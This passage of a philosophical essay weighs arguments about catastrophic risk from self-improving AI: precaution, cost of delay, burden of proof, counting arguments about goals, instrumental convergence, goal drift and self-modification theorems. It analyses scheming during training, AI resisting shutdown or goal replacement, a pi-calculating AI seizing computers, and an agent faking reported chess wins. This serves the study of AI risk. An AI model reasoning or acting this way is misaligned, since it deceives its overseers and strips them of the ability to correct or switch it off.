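Resnik holds that a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) argues in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that if we can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic, we must already be able to say something about its probability. He seems to be right, so a test of plausibility involves a rough estimate of probability. The estimate is good enough to exclude magic, but it can't separate a microbe with a one in 10,000 chance of escaping from one with an even chance.

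### When caution is dangerous too

The zero for stopping assumes that nothing bad happens if a careful developer stops. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argued that the strong form of the principle leads "in no direction at all" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A ban on self-improving AI might prevent the microbe, but it might also leave people without the tools to stop an engineered plague.

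One of the 2010 readers raised a similar worry, that the more effort a developer puts into safety, the more likely a competitor is to finish first. Suppose a careful team's AI carries a 1 per cent risk, and if the team stops, a careless rival will build one with a 3 per cent risk. Stopping is then worth about −30,000 units instead of zero, and the reader's calculation favours continuing. These numbers are invented too, but the example shows that the conclusion depends on what other people would do.

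Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein attacked a version hardly anyone holds. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and acting and not acting are rarely equally dangerous. Daniel Steel requires that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution not also rule it out. A total ban on self-improving AI might fail that requirement if a plague is a credible danger without AI to help fight it. Requiring biologists to approve each organism would probably meet it, because the AI could still work on a vaccine in the meantime. So Sunstein's objection damages the case for a permanent ban much more than the case for checking each generation.

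### What a year of waiting costs

Goertzel thought the gain from AI was far too large to treat as a single unit. He expected advanced AI to cure diseases, extend life and help protect people from other dangerous technologies. When some readers equated building AGI without a safety proof with killing everyone, he answered that avoiding AGI over speculative concerns was "killing my grandma".

About 170,000 people die each day, or some 62 million a year. Suppose, very generously to Goertzel, that a benign stable AI would prevent all of these deaths. A year's delay would then mean 62 million deaths. A catastrophe that killed a third of humanity would cause about 2.7 billion deaths, 44 times as many. On these figures, waiting a year saves lives only if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than about 2.3 percentage points. If the risk was 1 per cent to begin with, no safety work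 done in that year could lower it by that much.

A week of extra testing is easier to justify. On the same assumptions, it would lead to about 1.2 million more deaths, and would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about one in 2,300. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, both thresholds fall to a tenth of these values. People may therefore disagree about delay because they disagree about how many deaths AI would prevent.

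If we count future generations, the ratio is again above a million to one, since ten quadrillion lives is more than a hundred million times the number lost in a year's delay. But those lives are lost only if the catastrophe is irreversible. Someone worried about a recoverable catastrophe can't rely on that ratio and has to show that the catastrophe is probable enough to justify the delay.

The same difficulty affects maximin, the rule that when nobody knows the probabilities, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner, following the philosopher John Rawls, recommends it only when the alternatives have unacceptable outcomes and people care little about what they might gain beyond the guaranteed minimum. Goertzel plainly cared a great deal about those gains. Sunstein made the same point about AI in general, and added that a society facing a thousand possible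 catastrophes could ruin itself by paying to eliminate each one.

He still thought strong protective measures reasonable where the chance of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he named AI among his examples. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) had suggested buying an "option" against irreversible harms, which means paying now to keep the ability to prevent them later. For a self-improving AI, this could mean keeping factories and hospitals able to run without it, so that switching it off would still be practical at the fifteenth generation.

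### Who has to prove what

Goertzel and his critics each thought that the burden of proof lay with the other side.

They can both be partly right, because a burden of proof can apply to a belief or to an action. A critic who tells a developer "your twelfth version will probably cause mass death" needs evidence for that "probably", however large the disaster would be. A developer who wants to give the twelfth version a laboratory needs evidence that this is safe enough, even if the critic's argument fails.

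About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up the Wingspread statement in 1998. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. The proposer has to meet some agreed standard of safety, as a drug company does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that the proposer must prove safety with absolute certainty. If Goertzel was right that nobody can prove an AGI safe, demanding certainty would amount to banning it.

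Alessandra Arcuri has proposed sharing the burden of proof, so that opponents provide some evidence of serious harm and the proposer then provides information about the activity. Asking proposers for evidence makes practical sense because an AI's makers are usually the only people who can find its problems, and they have a motive not to look if the AI counts as safe until somebody shows otherwise.

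Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gave a different reason for not waiting for better evidence. Nobody can look up the yearly frequency of AI catastrophes, as one can for asteroid strikes, and nobody has a well-confirmed model showing that the probability is tiny, as physicists do for some imagined physics disasters. He thought this made AI catastrophes "more worrisome, not less".

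The lack of an upper limit on the probability should worry anyone who had assumed that the risk was negligible, because it removes their grounds for assuming so. But it doesn't provide a lower limit. If nobody has inspected a bridge for fifty years, I can't say that its chance of collapsing today is below one in a million, or that it is above one in ten. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that sharp jumps in machine intelligence were likely, but he presented this as his opinion and acknowledged that he couldn't calculate it from a confirmed theory.

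### What follows from not knowing

Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Sunstein calls it "essentially arbitrary" to treat every outcome on the list as equally likely, a rule known as the principle of indifference or of insufficient reason. We can see why by applying the rule to the path claim.

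If we give each possibility an equal chance, the probabilities depend on how we list them, even though nothing about AI changes between lists. If we list only "catastrophe on the path" and "no catastrophe on the path", each gets 50 per cent. If we list a recoverable passage, an irreversible passage, a catastrophic end and a good outcome, the path claim still gets 50 per cent, but the chance of a good outcome falls from as much as 50 per cent to 25. If we list catastrophe in the first generation, the second, and so on up to the thirty-fifth, along with no catastrophe, the path claim gets 35 chances out of 36, or about 97 per cent. An optimist could divide the good outcomes just as finely and make catastrophe look very unlikely.

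The principle of indifference works when there is a real symmetry, as with a well-shuffled pack of cards. If we knew that exactly one of 35 generations would cause a catastrophe, and had no information to distinguish them, it would be reasonable to put the probability that it was one of the first twelve at 12 in 35, or about 34 per cent. But this calculation assumes that there will be a catastrophe, and we would need other evidence to know whether there will be one.

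Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists, because people act as if they had probabilities whether or not they can state them. On the figures above, a company that builds now rather than waiting a year acts as if the wait would lower the risk by less than 2.3 points. Sunstein replies that one could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, and nobody would set policy by those probabilities. The company's choice may reveal what it believes about the risk, but that doesn't make the belief accurate.

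Complete ignorance is rare, though, and people may be able to defend a range even if they can't defend a single number. If good evidence put the risk of catastrophe before the AI became stable between 3 and 30 per cent, and a year's work would eliminate most of that risk, people could justify a year's delay without knowing the exact figure. An argument for a significant chance therefore has to provide a lower limit and a reason to believe it.

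### How small a chance is still too large

"Significant" could mean anything from one in a thousand to nearly certain, so the word is of little use without a number. Regulators of dangerous industries have had to choose numbers, and theirs are far below "likely":

- The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses one in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark for damage to a reactor core. Such damage doesn't necessarily kill anybody. In 1979, part of the core at Three Mile Island melted, and very little radiation escaped.
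- The US Federal Aviation Administration expects any failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A billion hours is about 114,000 years.
- The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs large dams, sees a growing case for action when a dam's expected loss of life exceeds 0.001 deaths a year. For a dam whose failure would kill 1,000 people, that corresponds to a one in a million chance of failure each year.

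If the total risk of catastrophe on the path were 1 per cent, spread evenly over ten years, a catastrophe would be very unlikely. But the yearly risk would be about one in 1,000, which is ten times the benchmark for core damage and a thousand times the figure for the dam, and the catastrophe could kill billions.

These limits don't transfer exactly. Regulators also consider benefits, and the benefits of a stable AI might be greater than those of any dam. But airline passengers choose to fly, whereas the people living downstream of the twelfth version's laboratory would have had no say. Still, 1 per cent is a reasonable minimum for a "significant" chance. Hardly anyone would board a plane with a 1 per cent chance of crashing, so a risk of that size matters even when the stakes are far lower than the future of humanity.

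Engineers can work to such limits because they have long records of how often pumps, valves and engines fail. No comparable record exists for AI systems that redesign themselves. A regulator with similar standards would have to refuse permission if the risk were known to be 1 per cent, and would have little basis for granting it while the risk was unknown.

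## The argument from the range of possible goals

With no failure record for AI systems that redesign themselves, people who expect catastrophe have mostly reasoned from the goals such a system could have. They argue that very few possible goals leave room for people, so an AI will probably end up with one that doesn't. When Goertzel assembled the case for the Scary Idea in his 2010 essay, he gave it four premises:

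1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost never be friendly to humans. It might ignore us entirely and reuse our molecules for its own purposes.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to diverge quickly into something with little or no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
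4. Unless the takeoff starts from a design with a proof of safety, it is highly likely to produce an AGI that doesn't respect humans' right to exist.

He found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible, but even then he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connectedness that works against "squashing other sentiences". He had no strong sense of how a takeoff would end if it began from an AGI that seemed friendly but had no safety proof.

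Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, reduced the argument to three steps: many possible minds are far more powerful than humans and indifferent to them; the AGIs that people build, and their descendants, will be indifferent too; and advanced AGIs that are indifferent to people will probably harm them. He called the second step the core of the argument, but thought reasoning could show only that this step was possible.

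### Intelligence, goals and common means

The argument relies on two theses that Bostrom set out in detail in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any end. For example, a navigation app finds the fastest route to a bank whether the driver is a customer or a robber. An AI could therefore be far more intelligent than any person and have no goal except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

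If the orthogonality thesis is true, we can't assume that a very intelligent AI will be kind. But the thesis doesn't give the probability of any goal. Goertzel objected to its use of the words "in principle". He noted that the laws of thermodynamics also allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, which nobody worries about. He wanted to know which goals a very intelligent AI is likely to have in practice.

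The instrumental convergence thesis is about the means an agent would use to pursue its goals. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea and listed five things that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal: surviving, keeping that goal, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources.

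One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It will calculate more digits if it has more computers, and none if somebody switches it off. People are a problem for it because they might switch it off, and because they are made of, and live on, material that it could turn into computers. Bostrom thought that even an AI whose goal was to make 32 paperclips might acquire resources without limit if doing so had no drawbacks, since it could use them to keep checking that it had made 32.

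If both theses are true, most possible goals would be enough to lead an AI to destroy people, even if it didn't hate them, because most possible goals take no account of people.

### Counting goals

Getting from "most possible goals" to "probably" requires a rule that turns numbers of goals into probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered one in a report on "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training would help it pursue that goal later, while an AI that behaves well without scheming needs a much more specific goal. By this reasoning, "more" schemers than non-schemers do well in training, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

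Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to memorise their training examples and learn nothing general. Their example was a network that learned to add four-digit numbers after seeing only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of functions that add those 992 pairs correctly and give any of the 19,999 possible sums for each of the others has more than 430 million digits. A function drawn at random from this set would get about one new sum in 20,000 right. Yet networks trained on this problem do generalise to sums they haven't seen.

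The bad solutions exist, but training avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on new examples, and produced some that were almost perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These networks often differed only slightly from good ones. In one comparison, ordinary training found a network that got 98.5 per cent of new examples right, although surrounded by bad solutions that scored below 53 per cent.

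Belrose and Pope traced the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives contradictory results depending on how we list the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the edge, and a random straight line is drawn across the circle from edge to edge. The problem is to find the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle.

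- If we pick the two ends of the line at random on the edge, the probability is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at right angles, the probability is 1/2.
- If we pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the probability is 1/4.

The question has no answer until someone specifies how to pick the line. Similarly, we can count an AI's possible goals, its possible behaviours or the possible settings of its network, and each count may give a different probability of disaster. None of these counts shows which goals, behaviours or settings training is likely to produce.

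Some readers of Belrose and Pope's essay defended a better version of the argument, which counts settings of the network's parameters. Many more settings produce a simple function, such as addition, than a complicated one, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. It also favours simple goals, but the simplest goal that produces good behaviour in training may not be the one people wanted.

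Another reader pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an AI was trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of collecting the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training rounds fixed this. The reader took this as evidence that training can find the intended goal without examples of every situation. A defender of the counting argument replied that such simple systems can't scheme. An AI that understood its own training could give the right answers throughout, whatever its goal was, so the coin game gives little evidence about such an AI.

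Carlsmith preferred a looser argument, that scheming deserves substantial weight because it could arise in many ways and we know of no reason why training would avoid them. Belrose and Pope thought their parody defeated this argument too, and put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. That seems too confident. People who expected large networks to memorise their examples were wrong, but their expectation wasn't unreasonable before the experiments. And trained networks' success on new examples doesn't exclude schemers, because a schemer would also do well on them until it had a reason not to.

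Counting possible goals may therefore give us some reason to worry, but our beliefs about training matter far more. One commenter on the 2026 post put the odds that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at one in 10^9999. Allowing for the effects of training brought the commenter's estimate to about 50 per cent, though the commenter admitted that these were the first numbers that came to mind. The post's author replied that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but that it isn't hard to create a selection process that favours legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to create a selection process that favours leaving people alive.

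More recent versions of the argument do refer to training. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that methods like today's will produce AIs with preferences very different from ours, and that these AIs will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The essay criticizes them for supporting this claim with an analogy to evolution and offering no theory that data could prove false.

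### How fragile are human values?

Training on vast amounts of human writing and judgement might give an AI system values that at least resemble ours, but the fragility premise is meant to show that resemblance isn't enough. Yudkowsky argued for the premise by imagining the removal of one human value at a time. An AI with every human value except an aversion to boredom, for example, might fill the future with repetitions of a single perfect moment.

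Goertzel replied in 2010 that human values have changed a great deal over time, already take many forms, and are "fairly robust". This is true of humans, but they all have nearly identical brains, need food and company, and usually love their children. Bostrom observed that even Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher, and Benny Hill, a slapstick comedian, have very similar minds compared with the full range of possible minds. The robustness of human values is therefore weak evidence about an AI whose mind is unlike a human's.

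Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, raised a stronger objection. Yudkowsky's example leaves out one value entirely, and she doubted that machine learning makes this kind of mistake. Human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might, and a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. A system that learns from many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong, and Grace couldn't think of a slight error in values that would be catastrophic.

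She also pointed out that people's values differ. If an AI's values differ from mine by no more than my neighbour's do, a future controlled by the AI should be no worse for me, on average, than one controlled by my neighbour. This offers limited reassurance, because some of history's worst dictators had human values too. Most people behave decently partly because others can stop them, and Grace acknowledged that as an AI became more capable, such incentives would probably keep it in check for fewer of the values it might have.

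She made one large exception, for schemers. If training accidentally produced one, its goals could be almost anything, and the comparison with faces would no longer help. Otherwise, the question is how close an AI's values have to be to ours, which she said nobody knows.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) considered how misaligned an AI would have to be to cause a catastrophe. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that this harm no longer affected its choices. Thorstad thought existing examples of misaligned goals were far less extreme than this.

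He also asked GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. It refused and gave good moral reasons. Its answer is evidence that a model can recognise what people value, so the old fear that an AI would misunderstand its instructions is less plausible. It is much weaker evidence of what the model would do if it had the power to act, because a scheming model would give the same answer.

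### From useful to worth taking

For the argument to work, an AI whose goals leave people out must also want resources enough to take them. Thorstad separated three claims that people often treat as one: that power may be useful for many goals, that many agents may therefore pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. He wrote that he finds money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne made a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying every rival, in part because they may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

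In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine whether agents will pursue whatever would be useful to them. He notes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. An AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for better technology or a stock of resources, since acquiring them would delay the milk.

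Gallow then granted Bostrom's side its most contested assumption and gave an imaginary superintelligence random desires. He did this by assigning every way the world could turn out a random number for how well it would satisfy the AI. For every set of desires that favours staying switched on, there is an equally likely opposite set that favours being switched off. He concluded that we shouldn't give better than even odds to the AI choosing survival, self-enhancement, new technology or more resources.

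He did find that the AI would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires, and choosing acts that give it more choices later. To illustrate the last bias, suppose an AI can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or continue and then choose among three others. If its desires are random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a three in four chance that it prefers to continue.

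A preference for more choices would sometimes be a reason to expect an AI to resist being switched off, but Gallow warned that it isn't the same as a preference for survival or power. In the river example, an AI that waits can still release the microbe next year, but it can't take the microbe back after releasing it, so a preference for keeping options open would count against the release. He concluded that the three biases may give us reason to worry, but can't show by themselves that catastrophe is the default outcome.

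As Bales and colleagues noted, Gallow's result concerns desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and real systems won't get theirs that way. This weakens both the counting argument and Gallow's reassurance. Companies want AI systems that can run projects lasting months, and for most such projects it is useful to have money and computers and not to be switched off. But Grace noted that an AI whose goals don't extend far into the future has little reason to accumulate anything, just as someone trying to win a timed chess game shouldn't stop to raise money for better chess lessons. To predict whether an AI will seek resources, we need to know which goals it has and how it weighs them against everything else.

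### Limits to a fast takeoff

A hard takeoff would leave people little time to discover any of this. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected AGI to approach that level fairly gradually.

A more technical objection concerns prediction, which an AI needs for almost any plan. Suppose an AI has watched 100 tosses of a bent coin and has to estimate how often it lands heads. If it knows nothing else about the coin, its estimate will typically be wrong by about five percentage points. Rewriting its own program wouldn't help much, because the information isn't in the data. It would need about 400 tosses to halve the error. More generally, an AI that already reasons well from its evidence can gain only limited predictive skill by modifying itself. Further progress would depend on new data, so anyone worried about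 AI should pay more attention to who controls the data.

The limit is real, but it may not apply soon. Current systems could be far from making the best use of their data, and if so, better programs would still help a great deal. Some abilities also need little new data. A chess program can improve by playing against itself, and a system that can copy itself a million times can do far more work without getting better at prediction. The objection makes an overnight takeoff less likely in fields that need slow experiments, such as biology. That wouldn't have helped the people in the river example, because the twelfth version had plenty of power but too little data about living things.

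### From the end claim to the path claim

If all four of Goertzel's premises are true, a takeoff will begin without a safety proof, and the resulting AI won't respect people's right to exist and will kill them. This would be a catastrophic end, so the premises support the end claim.

If an AI's goals never change, the argument gives almost no support to the path claim. An AI that is indifferent to people from the start might kill everyone in its twelfth generation, but its settled goals would have led to the same result, so the catastrophe counts as a result of the end state rather than the path. If an AI starts and stays benign, the argument gives no reason to expect a catastrophe. Such an AI might still kill people by mistake or, like Turchin and Denkenberger's young AI, because it was too weak to escape by other means, but we would need a different argument to expect that.

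The argument therefore needs an extra premise, which has three parts:

- For some period before it settles, the AI has goals that give people little or no weight.
- During that period, it already has enough power to kill billions of people or take lasting control.
- It uses that power before anyone corrects its goals, so its later improvement comes too late to prevent the harm.

If all of this is true, the AI's final goals could be anything, even excellent ones, and the path claim would still hold.

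In one respect, the path claim is easier to support than the end claim, because a single dangerous generation is enough. Grace once saw a generated face made of neon green goo, and guessed that people could make such failures rare. Suppose training has a 1 per cent chance of giving an AI indifferent goals. If each of 35 generations gets its goals independently, the chance that at least one has indifferent goals is about 30 per cent, though the chance for the last one is 1 per cent. If each generation inherits its predecessor's goals exactly, the chance that any of them has indifferent goals is only 1 per cent.

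But an indifferent generation causes a catastrophe only if it has enough power and uses it before anyone corrects it. Suppose it has enough power one time in ten, and then uses it before correction half the time. The hazard is then 0.05 per cent in each generation, and the total risk over 35 fresh draws is about 1.7 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how little of the result comes from counting goals, which affects only the one-in-a-hundred chance that a generation is indifferent. We would need evidence about laboratories, safeguards and the speed of development to estimate the other two probabilities.

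Bostrom's list of common means creates a further difficulty because it includes protecting one's final goals. If an AI does this, as he expects, an indifferent twelfth version will try to make its successors indifferent too. If it succeeds, any catastrophe will be part of the stable end state, not a stage the AI passes through on the way there. This argument therefore supports the path claim only if the AI fails to protect its goals or has no reason to try. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* defends the second possibility, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

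But an AI that tries to protect its goals and expects to fail could be especially dangerous. Suppose the twelfth version's only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and its engineers plan to replace that goal in a month. If it cooperates, it gets one more month of calculation. If it tries to seize the computers, it has a 5 per cent chance of keeping them for a century, which is worth 60 months on average, so it would do better to try. An AI that expected to keep its goal could wait until it was stronger and more likely to succeed.

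Most attempts with odds like these would fail. A failed attempt might warn people in time, but it might also do great damage, since an AI that cares only about pi would have no reason to limit the harm. How often an AI would face such a deadline depends on how its goals change from one generation to the next, and we can't learn that by counting the goals it might have had.

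## Whether goals drift while a system rewrites itself

The AI that calculates pi had a reason to fight because its engineers planned to replace its goal. But an AI's goals might also drift without anyone intending it, as a side effect of rewriting. Goal drift could make the path claim true even for an AI that starts out benign and ends up benign. The argument has four premises:

1. Each generation passes on its goals with small errors.
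2. The errors build up over the generations, and nothing reliably corrects them.
3. Enough of the goals within reach of this drift are dangerous that a long series of changes is likely to arrive at one.
4. The AI goes through many generations before its goals settle.

If all four are true, some generation will probably have dangerous goals.

### How a goal could change by accident

The first premise seems more plausible if an AI's goal is spread throughout the system than if it is stored in a file. Computers copy files perfectly, so the sentence "keep the river clean" would be the same in the fortieth version as in the first. But Turchin noted that a goal might also be a component that issues rewards, the values of a human mind copied into a computer, or knowledge spread throughout the system. In that last case, there is no separate file to copy, and any change to the system might change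 the goal.

A goal can come to mean something else even when its wording is copied perfectly. In Turchin's example, a robot told to remove all spheres from a room concludes that a human head is a sphere. A later version of the river AI might decide that a clean river is one with nothing living in it. Turchin thought an AI probably wouldn't change its final goal on purpose, but that the goal could drift when a new architecture had to encode it differently or when the AI's view of the world changed. The AI couldn't repair the error, because it would be judging the error by the changed goal.

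Testing each new version would catch some of these errors, but it takes a lot of work. A chess programmer told Turchin that confirming a 1 per cent improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games between the old version and the new one. Turchin expected the testing needed to find hidden faults to grow exponentially as an AI became more complex. An AI that didn't do enough testing would accumulate bugs at every stage.

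Like its own makers, an AI that builds a successor has to check that the successor shares its goals, and be able to switch it off before it is strong enough to resist. Turchin pointed out that the successor might rebel by refusing to be switched off, or the older AI by refusing to retire. People could be hurt in such a fight even if neither AI had a goal that was itself dangerous. But he also thought an AI might be better than people at making successors safe. If its makers had relied on a flawed theory of AI safety, it might correct the theory and apply the corrected version to its successors.

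### How errors add up

Small errors can cancel out, accumulate or disappear, and which of these happens matters a great deal over 35 generations. Suppose we could measure on a single scale how far an AI's goals had moved from the original ones. Each generation adds a random error with a typical size of 1, and the goals become dangerous at a distance of 10 in either direction. All these numbers are invented.

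If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, many of them cancel out. The typical distance grows with the square root of the number of generations, so it is about 6 after 35 generations. The thirty-fifth version has about a 9 per cent chance of having dangerous goals, but the chance that at least one of the 35 versions has them is about 15 per cent. In the other cases, about 6 per cent of the total, the AI's goals become dangerous and then safe again, which is the possibility that the path claim depends on.

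If each generation also moves a tenth of the way back towards the original goals, perhaps because people test and retrain it, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3. The chance of reaching 10 within 35 generations then falls below one in 1,000. If nothing pulls the goals back and the errors average 0.3 per generation in one direction, the average distance passes 10 at the thirty-fourth generation.

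Nobody has such a scale, and real goals can change in more than one way. Even so, anyone who argues from drift needs some idea of how large the errors are, whether they tend to go in one direction, whether anything corrects them, and how far the original goals are from dangerous ones.

### Why an agent would refuse to change its goals

The main argument against drift is that a capable AI would prevent it. The usual illustration is Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He doesn't want people to die, and he can foresee that he would kill some if he took the pill, so he refuses it. If he took it, he might be glad afterward that he had, but he makes the decision with his current values.

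Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI systems, which are more likely to achieve a goal if their future versions still pursue it. Bostrom thought protecting a goal was in a sense an even more fundamental motive than survival, because software can easily copy itself and so has less reason to care about any particular copy.

The reasoning applies only to final goals. An AI whose final goal is a clean river would switch from filters to microbes if it learned that microbes worked better. Its behaviour could therefore change dramatically, and dangerously, without any drift in its final goal.

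Bostrom also described cases in which an agent would change even its final goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make a deal. It might change its goals because others have preferences about them, or because it already has a goal such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete part of a goal if storing that part took too many resources given how unlikely it was to be needed. The agent intends these changes, so they aren't goal drift, but they could still surprise its makers. Deleting part of a goal is the most worrying case, because many rules that prevent catastrophes rarely apply. An AI that gave enough weight to the catastrophe would keep such a rule, but it might delete the rule if it underestimated the danger.

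People don't always protect their current values either, unlike Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. In Bostrom's example, someone decides to have a child, expecting to come to value it for its own sake, though they may not like children at the time.

### Three kinds of agent

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed Omohundro's argument mathematically and looked for situations in which it fails. In their model, the agent acts at each time step and also chooses its policy for the next step. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's next action from everything that has happened so far. In another version, the agent chooses its next utility function, which scores each step between 0 and 1 for how well things are going by the agent's goals.

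The agent tries to maximize its expected total score, but it gives less weight to later scores. It multiplies a score one step ahead by a discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1), a score two steps ahead by γ², and so on. If γ is 0.9, a perfect score of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

An agent that can change itself can calculate this total in different ways. It can score the future by its present goals or by the goals it will have by then. It can also assume that its present policy will choose all its future actions, or account for the fact that a different policy may choose them. Everitt and colleagues defined three kinds of agent based on these choices.

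| Agent | Goals used to score the future | Policy expected to choose future actions | Effect on self-modification | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present or future | Encourages it | May care only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | None | May damage itself |
| Realistic | Present | Future | Discourages it | Resists correction |

One example is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves, and finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function. A hedonistic agent gives itself a function that always returns the maximum score. It then has no reason to play well, only to make sure that nobody changes the function back, so it could be hard to stop. An ignorant agent doesn't understand that changing itself will affect how it plays, so it has no preference between changing and staying the same, and could ruin itself by accident. A realistic agent leaves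 its utility function alone because it foresees that the changed version would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts by modifying itself will also be optimal by its original goals. Choosing a next policy that did worse in some situation that could arise would lower the agent's expected score, so an optimal agent wouldn't do it. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after that.

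This result supports Omohundro only if the agent chooses perfectly every time and knows what each modification would do. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself. As Everitt and colleagues noted, a realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program so that it reported wins that never happened.

### Agents that make small mistakes

One might expect an almost perfect agent to be almost as safe. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that it may not be. They used the same model but gave the agent one of four imperfections:

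- It is a poor optimizer, whose choices can be worse than the best choice by up to ε.
- It is misaligned, with a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step.
- It is ignorant of the world, and its probabilities for what it will observe next are wrong by up to ε. (This is a different kind of ignorance from the one in Everitt and colleagues' model.)
- It is impatient, and discounts the future more heavily than it should.

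They then calculated how much of the achievable score the agent could lose from step t onwards in the worst case. For the poor optimizer, the loss can be as large as

ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

Since γ is less than 1, this limit grows exponentially with t. For the other three, the limit stays the same however often the agent changes itself.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and ε be 0.01, so the agent's plan can score up to 0.01 less than the best plan, out of a maximum of 10. Suppose it plans to change itself so that it works perfectly for 66 steps and achieves nothing from step 67 onwards. Measured from step 67, this loses the full 10. But at step 1 the agent multiplies that loss by 0.9^66, or about 0.00096, which reduces it to less than 0.01, so the plan is within the permitted error.

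With these numbers, the largest possible loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45 and the full 10 from step 67. If γ is 0.99 instead, the agent gives more weight to the distant future, and its loss can't reach the maximum (now 100) until step 918.

The misaligned agent can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 out of 10 with γ at 0.9. The limit for the agent that is ignorant of the world is

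2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

or about 1.65. These agents always make the best choice according to their slightly mistaken goals or beliefs, so they don't choose changes that look worse to them. But a limit that doesn't grow isn't necessarily small. If an impatient agent uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the correct one is 0.99, it can lose about 87 out of a possible 100.

These are all worst cases. Tětek and colleagues didn't claim that every such agent would do this badly, and a real agent's mistakes might be mostly harmless. Their analysis also leaves out any way for people to correct the agent. If somebody tested each new version by the original goals and rejected any whose plans fell short by more than ε, the loss would never exceed ε. The exponential growth therefore depends on nobody doing this, though it would be difficult to test a powerful AI so accurately.

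A useless AI and a deadly one can also get the same score in the model. The lowest possible score at each step is 0, which an AI might get by switching itself off or by killing everyone. Tětek and colleagues showed that being nearly rational doesn't guarantee that an AI will keep serving its original goals, but they didn't show how likely it is to stop serving them, or that people would be in danger if it did.

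### Stability protects bad goals too

If an AI does learn to protect its goals, it will protect the goals it has at that time. Suppose it first understands itself well enough to do this at the twentieth generation. On the invented scale above, 19 unprotected rounds of copying would typically have moved its goals by about 4.4. The AI would then have a reason to prevent further changes, including a change back to what its makers wanted.

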